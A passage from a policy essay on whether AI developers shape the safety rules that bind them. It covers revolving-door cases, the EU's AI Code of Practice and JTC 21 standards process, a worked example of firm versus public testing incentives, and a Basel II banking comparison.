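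Ball started at OpenAI almost eleven months after he left government. The plan sets no capability thresholds for developers, so little in it could have come from a safety framework. His views were also on record before he took either job. In the month he joined the White House, he published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI. He writes there that regulated firms often shape rules to suit themselves, and that this "need not be a corrupt" process, because officials know less than the firms and find it hard not to defer to them. OpenAI may simply have hired someone who already thought roughly as it would like policymakers to think. That would give rivals and voters a reason to watch what he does next, but it isn't evidence that anyone bought his opinions.

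In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Ball said he was making the move because a frontier lab is a new kind of institution and he wanted to help shape it. His work there covers OpenAI's internal governance as well as public policy. He arrived about six weeks before the company was reported to be rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It isn't public whether he contributed to the new text. If he did, a former official's ideas entered a company's rules, which is the reverse of what critics of overlapping authorship usually fear. Revolving Door Project also lists him as still a non-resident senior fellow at the think tank, so he may now be writing for a developer and a policy audience at once.

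An older case, Jason Matheny's, concerns staff more than texts. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, from records it obtained under freedom of information law, that he used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and those staff all had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The records show who knew and paid whom, but they can't show a safety framework becoming public policy during his time there, because the first such framework appeared fifteen months after he left.

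Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all sat on Anthropic's Trust at some point, Matheny and Christiano as founding members. One could read this as a company collecting people with influence over policy, or equally argue that a body meant to represent the public inside a company should include people with public experience.

### Writing for both at once

The clearest case of writing for both developers and government at once is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its two dozen authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and think-tank researchers. They published it in July, two months before the first responsible scaling policy. They argued that self-regulation was a useful first step but that governments would have to intervene. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register with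 regulators and report to them, and ways of enforcing the standards, possibly including licences.

The authors gave their affiliations and said that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. Anyone could read and reject their advice, so it was a more open form of influence than a private meeting. Still, company employees were proposing public rules that would bind their employers while those companies were working out their own.

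The paper may have influenced the law. As an example of how a regulator might define a frontier model, it suggested counting any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's order used the same threshold three months later, and California kept it. The match is weak evidence of influence, because 10^26 is a round power of ten just above the training compute of the largest 2023 models. An official who wanted a rule for the next generation of models would probably have chosen it without reading the paper. The EU chose 10^25.

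No American law has adopted the licensing that the paper raised as a possibility. Licensing would have been the paper's most burdensome proposal for the companies whose staff helped write it, but it might also have kept smaller rivals out of the market. Leaving it out may therefore have helped or hurt the big developers, depending on which effect would have been larger.

The cases compare as follows.

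| Who | Public text in question | Tie to a developer during the drafting | Sign that text moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | US draft guidance on misuse, 2024 | Past employee of OpenAI; left Anthropic's Trust on taking the job | Similar structure, but the idea was already public |
| Leung | British policy on frontier AI | Formerly at OpenAI | None that outsiders can isolate |
| Burns | None | Former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI | None, as he wrote nothing |
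| Cuéllar | California's 2025 report, which informed SB 53 | None known; joined the Trust afterwards | From report to law, with no known company source |
| Ball | AI Action Plan, 2025 | None known; joined OpenAI a year later | None known, and his share of the text is disputed |
| The 2023 paper | Biden's order and later laws | Several authors worked for developers | The 10^26 figure, which has another explanation |

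### What seventeen experts said

Since the named cases are so hard to establish, it may help to ask people who follow policymaking closely how influence works. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most worked in universities, think tanks or advocacy groups; one was a current congressional staffer and another a former one. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose models. In each interview, the first author showed the expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones currently mattered most.

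Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control over information in 9. Experts disagreed about the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry. Some thought it was already pervasive in Congress, while others didn't think it was a major issue yet but expected it to become one once there were AI rules to interpret. One expert compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry and would stay independent after working in government.

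Some of the experts worried that company safety policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, in effect set the agenda for regulation. This can happen without anyone changing jobs. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, so that it avoids new compliance costs while its competitors have to catch up.

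The same staffer recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress useful expert information, along with points that suited the company. Other interviewees said that some government posts have no public funding and depend on outside money, which companies can provide. A technically trained aide may well improve a bill but may also make a strict bill less likely, though Wei and colleagues add that stricter isn't always better.

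These are the perceptions of a small group at an early moment, before any American law on frontier AI had taken effect. The interviewers supplied a list of mechanisms, which probably prompted some of the answers, and they left out current company staff, the people most likely to offer an innocent explanation. A count of 15 means the subject came up as important in 15 conversations. It doesn't measure how often companies set the agenda or how much policy changed as a result. Interviews can reveal channels that leave no written record, such as salon dinners or an official's wish to be seen with a famous chief executive. Despite their worries, most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

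### What a hundred news articles can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a broader and more critical view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 mechanisms through which industry can capture regulation, in five groups that range from lobbying to evading the law. The three most relevant to authorship are in the group "conflicting involvement": the revolving door, taking part in rulemaking without a legal mandate, and officials owning a stake in the firms they oversee.

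The researchers then read 100 news articles and labelled the mechanisms in each. They drew 25 at random from a pool of articles on regulation and capture that experts had collected. The other 75 came from Reuters. The team searched for coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, narrowed 24,629 results to 181 relevant articles, and sampled from those.

They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms and labelled only 11 articles as containing none. The revolving door appeared in 10 articles, with six cases from the US, three from the UK and one from France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the articles that experts had collected but only 5% of the Reuters ones, and lobbying appeared in 40% and 3%, respectively. The Reuters figures are probably a better guide to ordinary coverage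 of AI regulation, although reporters don't usually see companies lobbying.

The labels also took some interpretation. Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, and dropped a label when one of them thought the evidence was insufficient. The procedure is reasonable, but the low initial agreement suggests that two careful readers can find different kinds of influence in the same article, or none.

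Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or show whether the mechanisms cause regulatory outcomes. It is a good catalogue of what to look for. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat AI capture as an emergency depends on a broader view of corporate power than the hundred articles could establish. The study also counts a mechanism as capture whether or not a bad rule followed. Burns would fit their definition of the revolving door because he came to a public office from companies in its field, even though he never had the chance to favour anyone.

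### When overlap amounts to capture

In their interview study, Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture more strictly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence exerted through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a rule that serves the public doesn't count as capture, even if a company's staff helped write it. Neither does a bad rule that officials wrote on their own, even if companies profit from it.

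Overlapping authorship shows at most that developers had a way to influence the rule. To show capture, a critic also has to show that developers used it, that this changed the rule, and that the change left the public worse off. The last step is often the hardest because people disagree about what the public interest is. The 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, some of which conflict, such as preventing harm and promoting innovation.

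Overlap is even weaker evidence of company influence when few people have the relevant expertise. Suppose a country has fifty people who could competently draft a threshold for biological risk, and half of them have worked for an AI developer. If a ministry picked five of them at random, with no company involved, there would be about a 97.5% chance that at least one had worked for a developer. The real proportions are unknown, but as long as the pool is small and many people in it have worked in industry, overlap will be common whether or not companies exert any influence.

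Drawing five panel members by lot protects their selection, but they might still share assumptions picked up at the same few companies and write them into the rule without being asked. Wei and colleagues call related effects cultural capture, in which officials are more willing to accept the views of people they know, resemble or admire. None of their interviewees thought that regulators already identified with the AI industry, but seven worried about deference to people with technical or social status.

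Peculiar details in a public rule would be better evidence of a developer's influence than a drafter's employment history. For example, OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological risk, but nothing about biology requires that year. If a public rule used the same baseline, its drafters very probably took it from OpenAI or from someone who had copied OpenAI. A round number like 10^26 or the general idea of a threshold would be much weaker evidence, because many people could arrive at either on their own. Dated drafts would help too. If a clause became weaker just after someone with ties to a developer joined the drafting, and nobody else had asked for this, the change would be harder to explain innocently.

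Neither test would catch influence that happens in meetings rather than through shared authors. For example, the White House shortened the review period in its cybersecurity order to 30 days after industry insiders objected, and their influence is fairly well documented. To call the result capture, a critic would still have to show that 30 days is too short to protect the public.

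## How did the EU try to keep companies from writing their own rules?

For its AI Act, the EU decided in advance who could draft the rules and who could only comment, whereas the White House heard the industry's objections in private. For general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice and the developers commented on it. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, a committee that includes many company employees writes the standards, and European Commission officials check them.

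### Thirteen experts write a Code

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the act late in the negotiations and left the developers' duties rather vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Standards bodies were too slow to fill in the details before the duties took effect in August 2025, so the act provided for a code instead. A developer can show that it complies with the act by relying on the Code or in some other way. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool for use while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

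The European Commission's AI Office set out the procedure in its *Call for Expression of Interest*, which closed in August 2024. Independent experts would chair four working groups and write the drafts. Developers, other businesses, campaign groups and academics would form a plenary and could comment on each draft in online meetings or in writing within two weeks. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the opening consultation received 430 submissions.

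Chairs could not have any "financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality. Applicants also had to declare any direct or indirect interests, though the office said only that it might publish the declarations. The chairs and vice-chairs worked without pay.

The Commission appointed thirteen people in September 2024. Nine of them, in three groups, wrote the safety and security section. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this section applies only to models that the act classes as posing systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Their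 vice-chairs were Markus Anderljung, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl and Marta Ziosi.

None of the nine worked for an AI developer, but some had already published on the subject. Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper with company co-authors, and Ziosi led *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. The office's test covers money and employment and would be hard to extend to opinions. Anyone with no earlier views on frontier AI would probably have known too little to draft the section.

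The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They had planned to finish in April, but the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

The safety chapter follows the form of a company framework. A developer that signs must write its own safety framework and assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what its model can do, and must not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. In most cases it also needs outside evaluators to test the model, which California's SB 53 does not require. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

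The EU had independent people write the requirement to have thresholds, but it let each developer decide where its own thresholds go, which is the more consequential choice. The chairs may have had little alternative, because they had nine months and there was no agreed measure of, for example, how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

### What the developers could still influence

The developers did not write the Code, but the AI Office gave them a form of access that nobody else had. In each drafting round, it invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they were the main parties who would have to follow the Code. It promised to share minutes with the whole plenary. The entry conditions were also easier for developers in one respect. A developer had to show that it operated in the EU or planned to, whereas a campaign group had to be based there and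 prove that it represented a wider body of people.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl published an investigation of the process. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported their conclusion that Big Tech companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the Code. The groups also said that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and more access than other participants. The Commission denied the claim about access, but the groups seem to be right on that point, since the office's own call describes the extra workshops. Still, people who have to carry out a rule know things about it that others don't, and a workshop with minutes is a fairly open way to learn those things.

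It is harder to tell whether the access weakened the text. The chairs published every draft, so anyone can look for clauses that became softer. Between the second and third drafts, for example, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. Company safety frameworks rarely cover discrimination, so the change brought the Code closer to them.

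Still, the act gives the chairs another reason for dropping discrimination as a compulsory risk. It ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The same definition mentions fundamental rights, however, which is a reason to keep discrimination. The chairs also kept harmful manipulation as a compulsory risk, although OpenAI's framework does not track it. If they had simply been writing what companies wanted, they would probably have dropped manipulation too.

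Companies could also refuse to sign. The AI Office planned to ask developers at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the Code, so the chairs knew that a strict text might get few signatures. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. Independence rules for drafters don't remove this kind of pressure. The Commission had some leverage, because it could impose common rules if the process produced an inadequate code, and a developer that didn't sign would still have to comply with the act.

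### The contractors

Thirteen unpaid people could hardly process hundreds of submissions alone, so the AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone of France and Intellera of Italy, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to help them. In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained about these contracts to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. They said they had first raised the matter with the Commission, which had not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

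Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* describes the commercial interests of two of the three contractors, the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and mentions CEPS only as the third. Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant to French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year drafting began. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns a lot from selling generative AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance". The Ombudsman had already warned, in a 2020 case, about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

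On the facts that Kroet gives, Wavestone had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, since it made money from a company that the Code would cover. It is much less clear that this affected the text. In its call, the AI Office described the contractors' work as logistical and administrative, such as "consolidating inputs". That may have been clerical work, but whoever condenses 430 submissions has some say over which objections a chair notices, and someone reading the draft could not tell that a sharp criticism had been summarised mildly. The office would have avoided the problem by holding whoever summarised the submissions to the same test as the chairs.

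### Who checked the Code

After the Code was published, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether it was adequate. Neither body sells AI models, and both had the power to reject the Code. They approved it on 1 August 2025, 22 days after publication.

The AI Office and the member states, which reviewed the Code, were less detached from it than an outside reviewer would have been. The AI Office had overseen the drafting, proposed the initial list of risks and worked with the chairs on consistency, and the member states had followed the process throughout. Rejecting the Code in the last week of July would also have left developers with new duties and no guide to them. The review was weak, however honest the reviewers were, because it came after the deadline for alternatives.

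A member of the European Parliament thought the assessment had missed something and complained of possible discrepancies between the act's requirements and the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry, which concerned energy consumption, in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Independent authors can also depart from the law, so a reviewer has to compare the text with the statute as well as ask who wrote it.

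### When the Code matches what companies already do

One way to look for company influence is to compare the Code with company documents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching each safety measure in the Code's third draft. These documents were mainly safety frameworks and reports published with new models. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

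A regulator would welcome this figure, because a measure that five companies already describe is evidently feasible, and a company that calls it impossible would have to explain why. A critic could equally take the figure as a sign that the chairs deferred to the industry and asked for little that it had not already offered.

The two sets of documents may also resemble each other because both drew on the Seoul commitments, which the developers had signed and the chairs knew. Some copying may even have gone from the Code to the companies' frameworks, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, when two drafts of the Code were already public.

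The unmatched measures would be more informative than the matched ones. If the chairs had deferred to the industry, they would have included few duties that no company had taken on, and those few would have disappeared from later drafts. It would also help to know how closely each passage matches, because a company that writes that it "may consult external experts" has addressed the subject of outside evaluators without promising to hire any. Even when five companies out of a dozen or more have matching passages, the measure may be new to many of the others. Stelling and colleagues were careful not to present their matches as evidence of legal compliance.

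### The committee that writes the standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes them. Companies join through national standards bodies, usually by paying a fee, and their employees can then help write the standards that their own products will have to meet.

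CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources for its January 2025 investigation, *Bias baked in*, and found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as belonging. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 23 and civil society for 13. Several large companies had more than one person on the committee, including Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, which each had at least four current employees there.

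The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the researchers' sample missed at least about a quarter of them, and they could not confirm every claim of membership. They saw no reason to expect a bias, but the sample might overrepresent consultants, because a consultant who wants clients has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

The European Commission has given two seemingly conflicting accounts of who took part. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it held no official statistics but cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

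Both counts could be roughly right. In the Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people came from neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent on the questionnaire, the non-industry side would have had 72, a bare majority. The dispute may depend on how one classifies self-employed consultants whose clients are unknown to the other participants.

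### How an internal policy becomes a first draft

Headcounts matter less than who supplies the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a working group often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on the topic sends it in. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said, and the closer the standard stays to a company's policy, the cheaper it is for that company to comply.

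Suppose a working group is discussing bias in hiring software. One company already compares its software's error rates for men and women and accepts a gap of up to five percentage points, and it submits the page of its policy that says so. A trade union expert now has to argue that five is too many. An academic who thinks the group should compare hiring rates instead has to persuade the others to start again. Either may succeed, but the company has proposed both the number and the method without having to defend them, and smaller firms with no written policy have no alternative to offer.

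Having more people in the group helps a company at the next stage, when the group looks for consensus. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries raised similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager. A member of one national committee said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the text. These accounts come from people who were unhappy with the process, and nobody from the companies gives their side. Shrishak's description is still easy to believe, because a committee short of time would welcome a finished draft even if nobody acted in bad faith.

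Company text can also enter European standards through ISO and IEC, which the European bodies have agreed to follow where they can. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's published list closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. Six of the seven such documents with a named editor had an editor from a company.

### A text that the reviewers refused

JTC 21 nearly adopted one of those documents, ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for it to serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that the document covered organisations and their processes, while the act regulates products. Its definition of risk also included risk to the organisation, which would have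 let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits.

The Commission examined the document and judged it unsuitable. The committee then went through it line by line, kept what fitted the act and wrote the rest itself. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

EN 18286 became the first standard that supports the EU AI Act. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and a small-business association ran the working group. The Commission's listing took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Companies that follow the standard are now presumed to comply with the act's article on quality management.

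This refusal is the best evidence in either process that review can make up for partisan authorship. People with an interest in the text wrote it and lobbied for it, and officials had the power to refuse it and did. But their case was easy, because ISO had published the document in 2023, before the act was final, and its idea of risk plainly conflicted with the law. Officials would find it much harder to spot a threshold that was only slightly too generous.

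The Commission can reject a standard that fails to meet the AI Act's requirements, but says it cannot interfere with technical content that does meet them. So where the act requires only that risk be "acceptable", a standard with a generous threshold might well pass. Seven officials follow the committee, JTC 21, as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but confirmed that the firm, which has people on JTC 21, would have no part in assessing the AI standards.

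### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had let companies dominate the committee behind closed doors. It wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which treats such standards as part of EU law.

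The Commission rejected the proposed rules, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a serious argument, because people who have built these systems know which tests work. But the Commission's own AI Office had avoided this problem a year earlier when drafting the Code. It applied the conflict rule only to the people writing it and let developers give them any input they wanted. A standards committee could in principle do the same by requiring that the editor of each document have no stake in it. It would then have to find, and probably pay, such editors for several dozen documents, whereas the Code was a single document that needed thirteen volunteers.

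Anjinho wrote again in April 2026 that the transparency of the committee's work remained unresolved. She decided the case on 25 November. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that the standards underwent "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

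She cleared the Commission's supervision, but that does not mean she found the committee balanced or company drafts harmless. By the time of her decision, the Commission had listed one AI standard.

### Separate authors were also faster

The two procedures differ on nearly every point that bears on authorship.

| | Code of Practice | JTC 21 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Thirteen appointed experts with no financial interest | Committee members, many of them company staff |
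| What companies can do | Comment, attend separate workshops, decline to sign | Submit drafts, edit, and sway national positions |
| Who can refuse the text | The Commission and the AI Board | The Commission; Parliament and member states can object after listing |
| Time taken | About ten months from the first meeting to publication | Almost three and a half years from the request to the first listing |
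| What each company still decides | Its own risk tiers | Much less, if the Commission follows its checklist |

The Code's process kept companies out of the drafting far better than the process at the standards committee, JTC 21, and it was also faster. Nine people could settle the Code's wording among themselves, while the committee needed consensus across dozens of national delegations. Much of the committee's delay on quality management came from an argument over a text that companies wanted. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because a standard has to be more exact and the committee had several dozen documents to work on. Still, the Commission was worried enough about the delay to consider issuing its own guidance to fill the gap.

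Under the Commission's checklist for standards, a text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and anyone should be able to repeat its tests. The Code's risk tiers would have difficulty meeting these criteria, since two developers can set them in different places and both comply. The independent drafters released their text on time partly because they left open where to set the tiers, the question companies most want to answer for themselves.

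Under the act, a harmonised standard can replace the Code once the AI Office finds one suitable, and a developer that followed the standard would then have the presumption of conformity. If the EU commissions that standard in the usual way, the developers' employees will be able to join the committee that writes it.

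## What changes when a company's rule for itself becomes a rule for everyone?

Employees of AI developers would have a good claim to seats on that committee. They have seen the models fail in tests that few outsiders get to run, and they would bring text that has already been used in practice. A company that works under its own safety framework learns which sentences are ambiguous and which tests are uninformative. It can fix an ambiguous sentence quickly, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research, whereas a state that had copied the sentence might not learn of the problem until a defendant's lawyer raised it.

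Companies also write faster than committees. The EU's first AI standard took longer to write than all nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Even Gallagher, a severe critic of the companies, grants in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead, because they understood their systems best, ordinary regulation couldn't keep up, and legislators had to build on the industry's approach to get anything passed.

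Separate private rules also let companies try different things and copy what works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that when recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it would help explain why safety frameworks spread so quickly after 2023.

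All of this is a good reason to borrow what companies know about testing, but a much weaker reason to borrow their view of how much danger the public should accept. A company's use of its own rule shows that the company can operate under it, but not that the rule is strict enough, because the disasters that frameworks aim to prevent have so far been too rare to measure.

### Why a sensible company stops too early

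A company's framework binds only that company, while a public rule also binds its rivals. A lax rule of either kind can harm outsiders. When companies have separate frameworks, though, a mistake in one doesn't spread to the others, and a rival may be doing something better. A mistake in a common rule affects every developer, and a company that already meets the rule has little reason to look for mistakes in it. The company can correct its own framework at any time, but only a legislature or agency can correct the public rule. The company's incentives as an author also change, because loose wording in its own framework saves it money, while the wording of a public rule can also raise its rivals' costs.

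The two kinds of author can reach very different answers even when both are honest and have the same facts, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model could cause $10 billion of harm, and has a 10% chance of doing so if it isn't tested. Testing lowers that chance, and each extra million dollars lowers it by a little less than the one before. After x million dollars of testing, the chance is 10% × e^(−0.1x), so about every $23 million spent divides the risk by ten.

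The firm expects to bear only a tenth of any harm. For example, it might own $1 billion in assets, which is all a court could take, so the other $9 billion would fall on people who are never compensated. The firm's own expected cost, in millions, is then x + 100e^(−0.1x), where the 100 is a tenth of $10 billion multiplied by the starting chance of 10%. The firm keeps spending until another million reduces its share of the expected harm by only a million. This happens when 10e^(−0.1x) = 1, so x = 10 ln 10, or about $23 million.

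A public body that counts all of the harm uses 1,000 in the formula instead of 100. It stops spending when 100e^(−0.1x) = 1, which gives x = 10 ln 100, or about $46 million.

| Spending on testing | Chance of the harm | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to everyone, firm included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| $23 million | 1% | $33 million | $123 million |
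| $46 million | 0.1% | $47 million | $56 million |
| $69 million | 0.01% | $69 million | $70 million |

The firm's best choice leaves ten times as much risk as the public's best choice. Moving from $23 million to $46 million would cost the firm about $14 million and leave society as a whole about $67 million better off. If a legislature copied the firm's figure into a rule for ten such developers, the expected loss would be ten times as large. The last row shows that a public body can also overspend, because past $46 million, a further dollar of testing prevents less than a dollar of harm.

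The numbers are invented, but in real cases too the gap should shrink as the firm's share of the harm grows. A firm that bore half the harm instead of a tenth would stop only about $7 million short of the public's figure. So a government can borrow company text more safely on subjects where the company itself has the most to lose. A developer would lose its most valuable asset if its model weights were stolen, so it will probably write fairly strict rules for protecting them. It would bear a much smaller share of the damage from a terrorist attack carried out with the model's help.

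### When the same figure is too high for a rival

A small rival in the same example has a weaker model that could do at most $200 million of harm, with the same 10% starting chance and the same response to testing. If all of that harm is counted, the rival should spend 10 ln 2, or about $7 million.

Suppose the large firm writes its own practice into the public rule, so that every developer must spend $23 million on tests. That is half of what the public would want the large firm to spend and more than three times what it would want the rival to spend. If the large firm earns $10 billion a year, it pays 0.23% of its revenue for tests it was already running. If the rival earns $40 million, it pays more than half of its revenue and may well leave the market.

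This can happen without anyone at the large firm planning it. Its staff could sincerely regard $23 million as the responsible amount, having spent that much themselves. But a reviewer who checks only whether the rule is strict enough will miss the damage to the rival, and one who checks only whether small firms can afford it may approve a rule that is too weak for large ones. A rule could avoid both errors by tying the amount of testing to how much harm a model could do, though someone would then have to measure that potential harm.

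### How bad must a harm be to count?

OpenAI and California each specify how large a harm must be before their strictest rules apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets it at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes.

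OpenAI's threshold is therefore at least 40 times California's for people harmed and at least 100 times for financial damage. The $10 billion harm in the example above would count as catastrophic in California, but OpenAI would not class it as severe.

OpenAI and California use their figures somewhat differently. OpenAI uses its figure to pick out the few capabilities that go through its most demanding procedures, and it deals with smaller harms in other ways. California uses its figure to set which risks a developer's published framework has to address. It also narrows the definition by listing the kinds of incident that count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

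Even so, copying the private figure would have changed the law a great deal, because developers could have complied with frameworks that ignored any attack causing less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Legislators chose their own figure, but a company can accept California's definition of a catastrophe and still set itself lenient thresholds for which test results point to one.

### When banks' own models set their capital rules

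Banking offers the closest test of what happens when a private method gains legal force. Regulators require banks to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, against their loans. Under a fixed weight of 100%, a €10 million loan to a company needs €800,000 of capital, however risky the borrower is. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into effect in 2007, let banks use their own models of how likely each borrower was to default. If a bank's model halved the weight, the same loan needed €400,000.

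Regulators relied on banks' own models for much the same reasons they now have for building on company safety frameworks. The banks knew their borrowers and already had working methods. Regulators also required banks to use the models in their own lending decisions, reasoning that a bank would be unlikely to want to mislead itself.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the outcome with loan-by-loan German records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks moved their loans over in stages and, for several years, had some loans under their own models and others still under the fixed weights. The researchers could compare loans within one bank and different loans to the same borrower. This makes it unlikely that the banks using models simply had worse customers.

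The banks reported lower risk on the loans that came under their own models, yet those loans defaulted more often. In a working-paper version of the study, the reported chance of default was 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rate, so a bank might report 2% for a group of loans that defaulted at 2.5% to 3%. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it.

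Large banks also gained at the expense of small ones. Models are expensive to build and get approved, so mostly large banks adopted them. Their capital requirements fell and they expanded their lending, while smaller banks stayed with the fixed weights. The German reform thus produced both distortions from the worked example, because the firms that supplied the numbers were not cautious enough and those that couldn't afford to supply them were at a disadvantage.

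Banks probably had a stronger incentive to bias their results than AI developers do, since a lower risk estimate reduced the capital they had to hold against every loan. In other ways, the AI rules are more vulnerable to bias. Under Basel II, regulators wrote the formula and banks supplied the inputs, whereas SB 53 leaves a company to choose the threshold as well as run the tests. German supervisors examined banks' models before allowing their use, yet the estimates were still biased. Behn and his colleagues could detect that bias only because loan defaults are common, but there is no long record of biological attacks against which to check a threshold for biological weapons.

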